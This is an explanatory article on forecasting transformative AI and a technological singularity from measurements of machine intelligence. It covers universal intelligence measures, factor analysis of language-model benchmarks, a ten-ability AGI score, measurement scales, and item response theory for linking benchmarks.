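# Using measurements of machine intelligence to forecast transformative AI and a technological singularity

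## What it means to forecast from measured intelligence

Forecasting from measured intelligence means testing AI systems repeatedly over the years, fitting a curve to the results, and extending it to estimate when machines will reach a chosen level. That level may be ordinary human ability, enough ability to remake the economy, or the level at which a technological singularity would begin, a hypothetical time after which people can no longer predict or control machine-driven progress. Engineers and demographers routinely extrapolate this way, but people disagree about whether intelligence is a quantity that can be extrapolated.

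The systems on such a curve are usually frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given time. The curve therefore tracks a succession of different systems rather than the growth of a single one. Researchers usually compare these systems using a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, a mathematical study of AI that helps to build better AI, describes the typical score as the fraction of a set of related tasks that a system can solve.

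Forecasts often concern either artificial general intelligence (AGI) or transformative AI. AGI is AI that matches people across most cognitive tasks, though definitions differ. *Can Intelligence Explode?* (Hutter, 2012) uses the term for general intelligence at the human level "or beyond", while Ord reports a common feeling that AGI requires roughly human performance on most of the capabilities that benchmarks cover, and notes that some researchers dissent. Transformative AI is AI whose effect on society is comparable to that of the industrial revolution. Because AGI is defined by its abilities and transformative AI by its effects, either could come without the other. For example, an AGI might change little if it cost more to run than the people it could replace, while a collection of narrower systems could change a great deal by taking over enough scientific research.

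### Three meanings of "singularity"

The mathematician I. J. Good described the oldest of the three ideas without using the word "singularity". In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), he defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Because designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design a better machine. Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would follow and leave human intelligence far behind. He added that the first such machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

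Good also answered an objection that matters when choosing which level of AI to forecast. B. V. Bowden had said on British television in 1962 that there was no point in building a machine with a man's intelligence, since people can already make human brains by having children. Good replied that if engineers could build such a machine, they could probably build an ultraintelligent one at double the cost. He gave no argument for the factor of two. If he was roughly right, the exact human level hardly matters to a forecaster, because an intelligence explosion would follow soon after machines reached it. Otherwise, forecasters can learn little about when an explosion would start from a date for human-level AI.

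Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, gave "singularity" its popular meaning in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993): "a point where our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". He thought this would result from the creation of greater-than-human intelligence, which could come from computers, large networks that "wake up", close links between people and computers, or biological improvement of the brain. He expected superhuman minds to create still more intelligent ones, but he defined the singularity by the limit it places on human foresight. Forecasters who extrapolate a curve may therefore try to date the event, but they cannot use the same curve to predict the decades after it, because such models by definition stop working at that point.

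In the remaining, mathematical sense, a singularity is a finite time at which a modelled quantity goes to infinity. In *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, the computer scientist Toby Walsh (2016) gives the example of $1/(1-t)$, which equals 2 when $t$ is 0.5, 10 when $t$ is 0.9 and 100 when $t$ is 0.99, and is undefined at $t = 1$. An exponential such as $2^t$ grows very large but is finite at every date. Walsh points out that many proponents of a technological singularity argue only for exponential growth, so the event they predict is not a singularity in the mathematical sense. Hutter uses "intelligence explosion" for a rapid increase far beyond the human level and "intelligence singularity" for infinite intelligence in finite time.

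Ord is unsure whether anyone working in the field believes that the modelled quantity will actually become infinite. Most expect the equations to stop fitting before then, and even Ray Kurzweil, the futurist who dates the singularity to 2045, thought a mathematical one unlikely. Some measures, however, can become infinite without anything extraordinary happening. Ord's example is the mean time between failures, the average time a machine runs before it makes a mistake. When the machine stops making mistakes on a given kind of task, this measure becomes infinite, while the percentage of correct answers only reaches 100. Ord makes much the same point about the 50% time horizon, a popular measure based on the length of the tasks that a model can complete.

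So if three people forecast "the singularity" for the same year, one may mean a feedback loop, another a failure of prediction, and the third a feature of an equation. Evidence for one of these is not necessarily evidence for the others.

### Three uses of repeated measurement

The least ambitious use is monitoring, which means testing each new frontier model in the same way and checking whether the pace of improvement has changed. This requires no view about where the curve ends, but it could help regulators. Ord's list of possible restrictions on AI that improves AI includes limits on how much capability may increase per month and enforced pauses at set levels. To apply a monthly limit, a regulator would need a scale on which a ten-point gain means the same thing for a weak system as for a strong one.

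Forecasters can also use measurements to estimate how likely a given kind of machine is by some year. Good made this kind of estimate without a curve. In a passage that Vinge quotes, he judged it "more probable than not" that somebody would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century. A series of measurements can inform such a judgement alongside other considerations, and a forecaster who only partly trusts the series can spread the probability over more years.

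Forecasting the date of an event requires the most from the data. Vinge, for example, noted that progress in computer hardware had followed "an amazingly steady curve" for decades. Largely on the basis of that trend, he wrote that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. Because the trend measured hardware rather than intelligence, the forecast also needs an assumption about how the two are related, and it helps to state that assumption explicitly.

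### The inference in six premises

1. Machine intelligence can be measured as one quantity, or a few.
2. Measurements made at different times are comparable, on a scale whose differences mean something.
3. The measurements follow a regular curve.
4. The curve continues, or changes in a way that forecasters can model.
5. A known level on the scale marks the event.
6. Scores carry over to work outside the test.

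If all six hold, the conclusion is a crossing date with a margin of error. For a quantity that doubles at a steady rate the sum is short. Let $A$ be today's value, $L$ the level that marks the event and $T$ the doubling time. The curve reaches $L$ after

$$t = T \log_2 (L/A)$$

years. The logarithm makes the answer forgiving in one way, since a level set twice too high delays the date by only one doubling time. A level set a thousand times too high delays it by about ten.

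Forecasting a date requires every premise on the list, but monitoring requires only premises 1 to 3, because a change of pace appears as a break in a previously regular curve.

The premises are easiest to see in a simple example, the distance of the spacecraft Voyager 1 from Earth. Voyager 1 launched in 1977, and in November 2026 it became the first human-made object to reach a distance of one light-day, which is how far light travels in 24 hours. Distance is a single quantity, measured in a unit that does not change over time. Strickland (2025), in *Voyager 1 will reach one light-day from Earth in 2026*, explains that the curve is regular because the craft has kept the same path and a speed of 38,000 miles per hour since it flew past Saturn in November 1980. Earth's own orbit also affects the distance, but engineers know that orbit and can include it in the model. The level to be reached,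 one light-day, is fixed by definition at about 16.09 billion miles. The measurement also translates directly into a practical effect, because at one light-day a command from Earth takes a day to arrive and the reply takes another day.

The forecast was accurate, as a forecast with six sound premises should be. About a year ahead, *Voyager 1 is almost one light-day from Earth* (Paul, 2025) reported that NASA's projections put the crossing on 15 November 2026. It came three days later, on 18 November, according to *NASA's Voyager 1 Hits Historic One Light-Day Milestone* (IBTimes UK, 2026), which adds that engineers calculate the moment of crossing from tracking measurements and the known trajectory.

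Another series from the same spacecraft, its electrical power, could be used to forecast the day it will have too little electricity to work. The Watchers' *Right about now, Voyager 1 is crossing a line* (2026) reports that the power supply loses about 4 watts a year as its plutonium decays. Watts are as measurable as miles, the decline is regular, physics guarantees that it will continue, and the instruments and radio run on that power. Only premise 5 fails, because engineers keep lowering the amount of power the craft needs by switching things off. They switched off the cameras in 1990, later the heaters and most of the scientific instruments, and in April 2026 a particle detector, which extended the mission by about a year. Paul can say only that the generators will run out "sometime in the 2030s". The failure of one premise out of six has widened the margin of error from days to years,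 and measuring the watts more precisely would not narrow it.

Forecasts of machine intelligence have had the same problem. Vinge describes a workshop in August 1992 at which participants argued about how much computing power a human brain has. A minority thought the largest computers of the day were within a factor of a thousand of it. Another minority suspected that single neurons do far more computing than people generally believed, in which case the computers might fall short by a factor of ten billion. Hutter says computing power doubles every 1.5 years. At that rate, closing the gap would take about 15 years for a factor of a thousand and 50 for a factor of ten billion, so the same trend reaches the brain's computing power in either 2007 or 2042. Vinge thought that if the larger figure was right, there might never be a singularity, because hardware progress would level off first. He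 also expected the software to be hard and to arrive only after the hardware had gone well past the brain, which casts doubt on premise 6 and adds to the 35-year uncertainty about the hardware.

### Walsh's objection

Unlike the hardware forecasts, claims that intelligence is "growing exponentially" usually have no unit, as Walsh observed. He wrote that whether growth is exponential depends entirely on the scale used to measure intelligence. The same growth becomes a straight line on a logarithmic scale, where each equal step stands for a doubling. A prediction that intelligence will explode is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the scale.

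Walsh called this a quibble. He assumed that intelligence can be measured, and he defined the singularity as the point at which that measure starts to grow exponentially on some "appropriate and reasonable scale". He then used other arguments, such as diminishing returns, to argue that such runaway growth is improbable, though he still expected machines to overtake people within 30 or 40 years. But the quibble matters more than he suggested for anyone who wants to forecast from test scores.

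Suppose that the best AI system scores 10 on some test this year and 20 next year, and that a score of 80 marks the event. A forecaster who draws a straight line through the raw scores adds 10 points a year and reaches 80 six years after the second score. One who draws a straight line through the logarithms doubles the score every year and reaches 80 two years after the second score. Both lines fit the data perfectly. The forecasts differ because forecasters don't know the true curve, so they extend whichever curve looks simplest, and that depends on the scale. If they knew the true curve, they could convert it and the threshold to any scale without changing the date. More data would narrow the choice of curve within the range that the data cover, but the event usually lies outside that range.

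The objection is weaker against a mathematical singularity than against exponential growth. Ord shows that if a quantity goes to infinity at some date, its logarithm goes to infinity at the same date, so two people who disagree about whether to use the quantity or its logarithm can still agree about whether there is a singularity and when. This no longer holds if one of the measures has a ceiling, as the percentage of correct answers does.

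It is unclear whether intelligence is a single thing that can be placed on a scale. Gamez (2021), in *Measuring Intelligence in Natural and Artificial Systems*, contrasts it with mass and charge, which have precise definitions. He argues that nobody can measure intelligence directly and that IQ, the familiar substitute, does not transfer well to machines. An IQ score records where a person stands in a human population, with the average set at 100 and each standard deviation worth 15 points. Gamez thinks it would be straightforward to program a machine to beat people at IQ tests, and he doubts that this would reveal what the many kinds of AI system have in common. Legg (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, held that without a more precise definition of intelligence, researchers would lack reliable ways to measure progress towards generally intelligent machines.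 The paper tests a definition that covers any agent in any computable environment, but no one can calculate it exactly.

One option is to use an easily measured proxy for intelligence. *A Finite-Time Technological Singularity Model With Artificial Intelligence Self-Improvement* (2020) uses processor performance. It sets the human level at $10^{19}$ operations per second, about 100 times the performance of machines at the time, and the predicted date of the singularity then depends only on the initial growth rate and the size of that gap. The paper concedes that processor performance is an imperfect proxy but considers this a smaller problem for models of its kind, since the same reasoning applies to other measures. Ord's result gives that argument some support, but only for measures that go to infinity together, and he doubts that even unlimited computing power would make a system good at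 every kind of intellectual task. Walsh illustrated the same doubt with an example adapted from Vinge, in which a dog that thinks faster is still unlikely to play chess.

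## One number or several factors

Premise 1 requires that intelligence can be expressed as a single number, which is harder to establish than it is for processor speed. Some researchers have tried to derive such a number from a mathematical definition that covers every possible system, and others have looked for one in the statistics of test scores.

### Universal measures

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, wanted a measure that did not depend on which other systems happened to exist. They thought that a relative score like IQ would not suit machines, because some machines may perform many orders of magnitude better than others and the whole distribution shifts as technology advances. They also could not assume that a machine would understand instructions. Researchers who test animals have the same difficulty and get round it by rewarding the behaviour they want. Legg and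 Hutter did likewise, and defined the intelligence of an agent as

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)} \, V_\mu^\pi$$

Here $\pi$ is the agent, which can be anything that takes in observations and rewards and chooses actions. Each $\mu$ is an environment, such as a maze or a game, and $E$ is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and in which the total reward is finite. $V_\mu^\pi$ is the total reward the agent can expect in environment $\mu$. $K(\mu)$ is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. The factor $2^{-K(\mu)}$ halves an environment's weight for every extra bit. If the maximum total reward in each environment is 1, mastering an environment with a 3-bit program adds 1/8 to the agent's score, and mastering one with an 8-bit program adds 1/256.

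Legg and Hutter justified this weighting by Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports their idea of judging intelligence by decisions in a wide range of environments but rejects Occam's razor as a reason for the formula. The disagreement matters for forecasting because different weights could rank the same two systems differently.

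Nobody can compute the sum, because it covers infinitely many environments and no algorithm can find the shortest program for every one. Such an algorithm would have to determine which shorter programs eventually stop running, and Turing proved that no program can do this in general. The length of the shortest program also depends on the programming language. *Universal Intelligence* notes that switching languages changes $K$ by at most a constant, which is small for reasonable languages. But $K$ is in an exponent, so a ten-bit difference changes a weight by a factor of about a thousand. The measure is still useful as a definition, because it makes "intelligence" precise enough to prove things about. For example, Legg notes that AIXI, an idealised learning agent Hutter had described earlier, gets the highest possible score.

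Hernández-Orallo and Dowe (2010), in *Measuring universal intelligence*, tried to turn Legg and Hutter's definition into a practical test. They wanted a computable measure of complexity and a sample of environments in place of the infinite sum. A small sample gives a reliable score only if the environments are well chosen. Each one must separate good agents from bad ones, react immediately to the agent's actions, and be balanced in its expected score, so that no agent benefits from being given a generous environment. The test adjusts the environments to the agent's level. It is called an "anytime test" because the examiner can stop it at any moment and get an approximate score, which becomes more precise the longer the test runs. It also gives complex environments more weight than Legg and Hutter did.

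Both proposals measure intelligence by rewards, and Gamez thinks this is a mistake. He points out that a computer variable named "reward" is no different from one named "punishment", because the names mean something only to the programmer. A machine that sets its own goals could choose ones that take no intelligence to achieve. For example, in an environment that flips at random between 0 and 1, it could adopt every possible sequence as a goal and never fail. It could also simply increase its own reward variable. And if two agents make the same good plan for moving a heavy rock 50 metres, only the stronger one gets the reward, although they are equally intelligent.

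Most of these objections do not apply to the formal versions of the idea. In Hernández-Orallo and Dowe's set-up, the environment issues the rewards and the agent chooses from a fixed set of actions, so it cannot invent easy goals or win by strength. The objection about labels is harder to answer, because a capable system not built to pursue reward signals might ignore them and score badly. An examiner could not tell whether such a system was ignoring the rewards or was too stupid to earn them.

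Gamez's own measure, presented in *P* (Gamez, 2025), uses prediction instead. It adds up the accuracy of an agent's predictions in its normal environment, then adjusts the total for the complexity of the predictions and of the environment as the agent perceives it. Gamez hopes to place people, animals and AI systems on one ratio scale, which has a true zero, so that calling one "twice as intelligent" as another would be meaningful. He has tried the algorithm on an agent in a virtual maze and on one that predicts time-series data. The adjustment again uses Kolmogorov complexity, which any practical version has to approximate. Forecasters would also need scores for several years of frontier models, which these two small demonstrations do not provide.

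### How factor analysis works

In 1904, the psychologist Charles Spearman observed that people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on the others, and to explain this pattern he proposed a single "general intelligence", or *g* (Krakauer, 2026, *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*).

To extract such a factor, a researcher gives the same tests to many people, rescales the scores so that every test has the same spread, and calculates the correlation between each pair of tests. The researcher then finds the weighted sum of the test scores that captures the most variation between people. This weighted sum is the general factor, and a test's loading is how strongly it is linked to the factor. After subtracting the general factor from the scores, the researcher can look for further factors in what is left. Principal component analysis, the simplest version, divides up all the variation,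 while factor analysis in the strict sense sets aside variation specific to a single test. The percentages of variation that the two methods attribute to a factor are therefore only roughly comparable.

The arithmetic is simple when all the tests correlate equally. With $K$ tests and a correlation of $r$ between every pair, the first principal component accounts for a share of

$$\frac{1 + (K-1)\,r}{K}$$

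of the variation. Twelve unrelated tests give 1/12, or about 8%. Twelve tests that correlate at 0.45 give 50%. Human beings are close to this second case: Ilić and Gignac (2023), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, put the typical correlation between human mental tests at 0.45 to 0.50 and the share of the general factor at 40 to 50%.

The rest of the variation also has a structure. The Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which most modern intelligence tests follow, puts *g* at the top, about 16 broad abilities such as fluid reasoning and short-term memory below it, and dozens of narrow abilities at the bottom. Psychologists still disagree about what *g* is. Spearman thought of it as a kind of mental energy. Krakauer describes a rival account in which each test draws on many small processes, and the tests correlate because they share some of them. On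 that account, *g* is a useful summary but doesn't cause anything.

### What it finds in language models

The same method works on language models, the text-trained systems behind chatbots, with models in place of people and benchmarks in place of tests. Early studies disagreed about the number of factors. Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023), in *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, analysed 29 models on 27 tasks and found an average correlation of 0.56. They settled on three factors. Comprehension explained 33% of the variation, language modelling (predicting the next word in ordinary text) explained 31%, and reasoning explained 17%. Ilić and Gignac analysed 591 models on 12 tests and found an average correlation of 0.73. One general factor explained 65.6% of the variation, and they also found a smaller factor for knowledge and reading.

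Neither result is very secure. The three-factor model fitted poorly, as one would expect with data from 29 language models, although a second analysis with a method better suited to small samples grouped the tasks similarly. Ilić and Gignac had expected four factors matching broad human abilities, but that model gave no interpretable solution, so they adjusted it to the data afterwards to get the one they report.

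Later work mostly finds one large factor and perhaps two small ones. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024) interprets its first component as general capability, its second as reasoning, especially in mathematics and code, and its third as programming. Within each family of models, the components rise linearly with the logarithm of the computing power used in training, which helps forecasters by tying ability to a quantity they can measure. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports a single factor that explains 75% of the variation among 156 models on 10 benchmarks. In *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026), the first factor explains almost 70%, but up to three components are larger than random data would produce, and the main experiments use three.

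These percentages depend heavily on which tests are included. Ilić and Gignac concede that theirs may be inflated, because none of the 12 tests covered vision, short-term memory or processing speed. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* attributes its 75% partly to a fault in the benchmarks, many of which measure the same thing. Long tests also raise the percentages, because their scores contain less random error and so correlate more strongly. When Ilić and Gignac kept only the six tests with 52 questions or fewer, the average correlation fell from 0.73 to 0.63, which is still higher than in people.

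Two abilities that both improve over the years will correlate across models of different ages even if nothing connects them, so a general factor could also arise from progress over time alone. Krakauer checked this with 19 models and five benchmarks, which covered general knowledge, school arithmetic, competition mathematics, programming and graduate-level science. One component explained 90% of the variation. He then fitted a trend line against release date for each benchmark and analysed only how far each model's score was above or below the line. One component still explained 77% of the variation, so the general factor is mostly not a by-product of everything improving at once.

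Krakauer also argues that the general factor is weakening as AI developers specialise. On four benchmarks, it accounted for 92% of the variation in scores among models released between March 2023 and March 2024, and 64% among those released from September 2024, when reasoning models arrived. The later group contains only four models, and he says the data cannot confirm a second factor. Four models can differ in at most three independent ways, so the largest component would account for at least a third of the variation even if the scores were unrelated.

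Krakauer's other evidence is what remains after subtracting the general factor from the five benchmarks. The remainders have an average correlation of −0.24, which he takes as a sign of specialisation that the general factor hides. But the five benchmarks carry almost equal weight, so the remainders must sum to roughly zero, and five equally variable quantities that sum to zero always have an average correlation of −0.25. The individual pairs are more informative. The remainders for competition mathematics and graduate science rose and fell together (0.59), as did those for school arithmetic and programming (0.53), while those for school arithmetic and graduate science moved in opposite directions (−0.80).

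Burnell and colleagues found a similar opposition. Models trained to follow instructions tended to be better at reasoning (a correlation of 0.44) and worse at language modelling (−0.50). With only 29 models, this is weak evidence of a trade-off. If there is one, a gain in one ability will partly offset a loss in the other when both are combined into a single number.

### A property of the population

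Gamez has a more basic complaint, that IQ comes from a population and "does not correspond to a property of a particular individual". The same complaint applies to a general factor. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe thought that a "machine intelligence quotient" made no sense, because machines have no species from which to draw a homogeneous sample. Language models are a strange population. As Krakauer points out, engineers design each model to improve on its predecessors, train the models on overlapping collections of text, and aim at benchmarks they already know.

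People with long arms usually have long legs, so a single "size" factor describes human limbs well. That factor depends on which bodies someone measured, and an engineer could build a robot with long arms and short legs. Arm length, however, is a definite property of each person. *AI Evaluation* (2014) similarly defines a cognitive ability as a property of an individual system that allows it to perform well in a range of information-processing tasks, and counts general intelligence as the broadest such ability.

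So the objection succeeds against the claim that a general factor is a mechanism inside each model. A forecaster can still fix a set of tests and weights and score each model separately, since that total doesn't depend on any other model. (Fitting abilities and task difficulties jointly, as item response theory does, raises further questions of scale.) But the reason for trusting a single total is that the abilities have so far risen together, and a developer who trains the next model differently could improve some of them without the others.

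### The ten-ability AGI score

Reporting the abilities separately is one way to avoid relying on that correlation. In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) define AGI as AI that equals or surpasses a well-educated adult in both the range of its mental abilities and its skill at each. They based their list of abilities on the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory. According to *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026), Hendrycks and colleagues started with 16 broad human abilities, dropped six physical or sensory ones such as smell and touch, and derived ten abilities for machines from the rest. Each is worth 10% of the total, and 100% means AGI. They published scores for two of OpenAI's models.

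| Ability (maximum 10%) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

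The weakest ability by far is long-term memory storage, such as recalling today what a user said yesterday. Speed did not improve either, because both models were quick with text but slow with images and sound or unable to process them. Memory retrieval also did not improve, and both models scored zero for avoiding hallucinations, which are false statements made with confidence.

A straight line through the two totals rises by 15 points a year and reaches 100 in 2028, while a straight line through the two scores for memory storage stays at zero. Two points are far too few for a forecast, but they show how much a forecast can depend on whether it uses the total or the profile of separate scores. Hendrycks and colleagues prefer the profile and warn that the total could mislead. They add that developers can use a model's strengths to hide its weaknesses, for example by giving it a very long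 text to work from in place of a memory, or a search engine in place of reliable recall. They expect such workarounds to fail on tasks that need days or weeks of accumulated context, and think that mistaking them for real breadth leads to bad estimates of when AGI will arrive.

The scoring leaves a lot to judgement. The definition specifies tasks but not a fixed set of questions, so people grade each model by hand and may disagree. Scores come in whole percentage points, so a model whose memory improved from very poor to poor could still get a zero. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) approves of borrowing the list of abilities from a theory that AI researchers cannot revise to suit themselves, but objects that the weights, the conditions of the memory tests and the rule for combining scores are still discretionary. Both published totals also predate the models of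 2026, so 57% should not be taken as the current state of the art.

Studies of language models find one dominant factor, while this score shows a profile with large gaps. Both results can be right because factor analysis works on differences between models. If every model scores zero on some ability, there are no differences to analyse. Factor analysis would therefore miss long-term memory storage, as well as any ability the benchmarks don't test. The ten abilities are a checklist of what people can do, not factors found in machines. When Ilić and Gignac looked for four human broad abilities in their 591 models, they did not find them.

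### Types of intelligence, averages and minimums

A factor profile places a system at a point in a space with one dimension for each factor. We can then define a type of intelligence as a region of that space, containing all the profiles that meet certain conditions. This is close to Krakauer's suggestion that different forms of intelligence, animal or artificial, occupy "different subspaces of competence". AGI as Hendrycks and colleagues define it is the corner of the space where all ten scores are at their maximum. They also name other kinds of AI that could come before or after AGI, including one that can mount sophisticated cyberattacks on critical infrastructure and one that can do all AI research and development without people. A forecaster could describe each of these as a region with high requirements on a few factors and none on the others, and estimate when a frontier model will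 enter it. The estimate depends on the chance that all the required factors cross their thresholds by a given year, which is smaller than the chance for any one of them unless they all cross at the same time.

The shape of the region matters as much as its location. If systems are graded on ten abilities, each worth 10 points, requiring a total of at least 90 allows in systems with uneven abilities, while requiring at least 9 on every ability excludes them. Suppose that two companies each release a new system every year and grade it this way. One company's systems are equally good at all ten abilities. The other's are equally good at nine but score zero on the tenth, long-term memory.

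| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even system, each ability | 4.5 | 6.3 | 8.1 | 9 |
| Uneven system, nine abilities | 5 | 7 | 9 | 10 |
| Uneven system, memory | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total for either system | 45 | 63 | 81 | 90 |
| Minimum, even system | 4.5 | 6.3 | 8.1 | 9 |
| Minimum, uneven system | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The companies have equal totals every year, but one has doubled its minimum score in three years while the other's minimum has not risen. Suppose that in year 5 the second company solves the memory problem completely. Its total rises by an unremarkable 10 points, but its minimum jumps from 0 to 10. Before then, forecasters could not have learned from the total how much the system still lacked, or from the minimum how close it was.

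There are rules in between. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) argues that general intelligence means being good enough in every domain, and compares models under a range of averaging rules that differ in an exponent $p$. The standard formula for such an average of $n$ scores $s_i$ is

$$M_p = \left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s_i^{\,p}\right)^{1/p}$$

When $p = 1$, this is the ordinary average, and lowering $p$ makes a weak score pull the result down more. The even system of year 4 gets 9 out of 10 whatever the exponent. The uneven one gets 9 when $p$ is 1, 8.1 when $p$ is 0.5, and close to 0 as $p$ approaches 0.

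Averaging the scores is right only if strengths can fully make up for weaknesses, at a fixed rate, in the work being forecast. Using the minimum is right only if they can't make up for them at all. The minimum also depends on a single test and on which abilities are on the list. If smell were put back among the ten, for example, every system without a chemical sensor would have a minimum of zero. The minimum is therefore useful only if there is a good case that every ability on the list is necessary. It is plausible that an AI doing research on its own needs long-term memory, but hard to believe that it needs smell.

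## Measurement scales and combined capability indices

Adding up a system's scores, or comparing this year's total with last year's, makes sense only if a one-point difference represents the same amount everywhere on the scale. Premise 2 of the forecaster's inference requires this, but only some types of scale have this property.

An ordinal scale gives only an order, like the finishing places in a race, which don't show whether the runner in second place was a metre or a lap behind the winner. On an interval scale, such as degrees Celsius, equal differences in the numbers mean equal differences in the quantity, but the zero is a convention. A ratio scale, which Gamez hopes to build for intelligence, also has a true zero.

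A claim about growth is safe if it stays true when people re-express the numbers in any way the scale allows. Calling a rise from 10°C to 20°C a doubling is not safe, because the same temperatures are 50 and 68 in Fahrenheit. But it is safe to say that this rise is twice the rise from 20°C to 25°C, which is true in either unit.

| Scale | How people may re-express the numbers | Claims about progress that make sense |
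|---|---|---|
| Ordinal | Any rule that keeps the order | "The new model is better"; "a model passed this level in May" |
| Interval | Multiply by a positive constant, then add any constant | Also "it improved twice as much this year as last"; "progress is speeding up" |
| Ratio | Multiply by a positive constant | Also "it is twice as capable"; "capability grows by 50% a year" |

The claim that AI capability is growing exponentially needs a ratio scale. With an interval scale, a forecaster can make the weaker claim that yearly gains are growing by a constant percentage.

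### Chess ratings and chess odds

Chess has two good scales, and they give different pictures of the same progress. Players and programs have Elo ratings, which predict results from the difference between two ratings. Leaving draws aside, the odds that player A beats player B are

$$\text{odds} = 10^{(R_A - R_B)/400}$$

so a lead of 400 points means ten wins for every loss. Ord points out that an Elo rating is only the logarithm of a more basic quantity, the player's strength in what statisticians call the Bradley-Terry model. In that model the odds are simply the ratio of the two strengths. Strength has a true zero, the strength of a player who never beats anyone, so it is a ratio scale. The zero of the Elo scale is arbitrary. A player rated 2800 is not twice as strong as one rated 1400, but about 3,000 times as strong, if strength means odds of winning.

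Suppose a chess program starts level with a fixed opponent and gains 100 Elo points a year. Its rating grows linearly, but its odds of beating the opponent grow exponentially, multiplying by about 1.8 each year to reach 10 after four years and 100 after eight. Ord says this difference between scales has misled researchers who contrast the "linear" progress of chess programs with faster progress in other fields, since the chess results could equally well have been reported as exponential.

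### One series of models on three scales

The same trick works with test scores. Suppose a company releases one model a year, tests each on the same large set of questions, and finds that the ratio of right to wrong answers triples every year.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Year 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Percent correct | 50.0 | 75.0 | 90.0 | 96.4 | 98.8 |
| Log-odds | 0 | 1.10 | 2.20 | 3.30 | 4.39 |
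| Odds (right answers per wrong one) | 1 | 3 | 9 | 27 | 81 |

Measured in percentages, progress is slowing sharply, with yearly gains of 25, 15, 6.4 and 2.4 points. The log-odds (the natural logarithms of the odds) rise by a steady 1.10 a year, and the odds triple each year. All three rows contain the same information, because each can be calculated from either of the others.

In every row, the models are in the same order and the company passed 90% correct (log-odds of 2.20, or odds of 9) in year 3. The speed of progress depends on the scale. The gain from year 2 to year 3 was 60% as large as the gain from year 1 to year 2 in percentage points, equally large in log-odds, and three times as large in odds. The halfway point between the first model and the last also depends on the scale. It came just before year 2 in percentage points, in year 3 in log-odds, and after year 4 in odds. Walsh's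 objection to claims of exponential growth therefore applies equally to a claim that AI is halfway to human level.

The right row to use depends partly on the work. If a person checks every answer anyway, the percentage of correct answers is a fair guide to the time saved. If one mistake ruins a long piece of work, the number of correct answers between mistakes matters more, so going from 96.4% to 98.8% is a large improvement.

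### Linking tests that different models took

No single test can provide a long series, because weak models score near zero on a hard test and strong ones score near the maximum on an easy one. School examiners had a similar problem when they wanted to compare students who had sat different papers, and item response theory was one solution. It estimates the ability of the test-takers and the difficulty of the questions together, from the pattern of right and wrong answers. In its simplest form, called the Rasch model, a test-taker of ability $\theta$ answers a question of difficulty $b$ correctly with probability

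$$P = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta-b)}}$$

This has the same form as the Elo formula, with the question in place of the opponent. The log-odds of a right answer are $\theta - b$, so one more unit of ability raises the log-odds by one on every question.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, adapted this method to AI. Most of them work at Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects data on AI, and the others at Google DeepMind. Because results for single questions are often unavailable, they treated each benchmark as if it were one question with a score between 0 and 1:

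$$\text{score}(m,b) = \sigma\big(\alpha_b\,(C_m - D_b)\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

Here $C_m$ is the capability of model $m$, $D_b$ is the difficulty of benchmark $b$, and $\alpha_b$ is the benchmark's slope. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The slope determines how quickly scores rise with capability around that point, and it is low for a benchmark that mixes very easy and very hard tasks.

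Epoch AI's *Methodology* illustrates the slope with two equally difficult benchmarks, WeirdML and ARC-AGI. WeirdML consists of unusual machine-learning tasks, and ARC-AGI consists of abstract puzzles. When a model's capability rises by 10 points around the middle of the range, its expected score rises from 39% to 59% on WeirdML and from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI. Going from 20% to 80% takes about 35 points on WeirdML but only 13 on ARC-AGI. A sudden jump in the ARC-AGI score may therefore reflect the same gain in capability as a slow rise on WeirdML.

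This formula lets researchers compare two models that have no test in common. Suppose an old model took only an easy test, a new one took only a hard test, and a third took both. Suppose also that both slopes are 1.

| | Easy test | Hard test | Estimated capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 50% | not taken | 0 |
| Middle model | 88% | 27% | 2 |
| New model | not taken | 73% | 4 |

If we set the old model's capability to 0, the easy test's difficulty is also 0, because the old model scored 50% on it. The middle model scored 88% on the easy test, which corresponds to log-odds of 2, so its capability is 2. It scored 27% on the hard test, which corresponds to log-odds of −1, so the hard test's difficulty is 3. The new model scored 73% on the hard test, which corresponds to log-odds of 1, so its capability is 4. We can also fill in the empty cells. The new model should get about 98% on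 the easy test, and the old model about 5% on the hard test.

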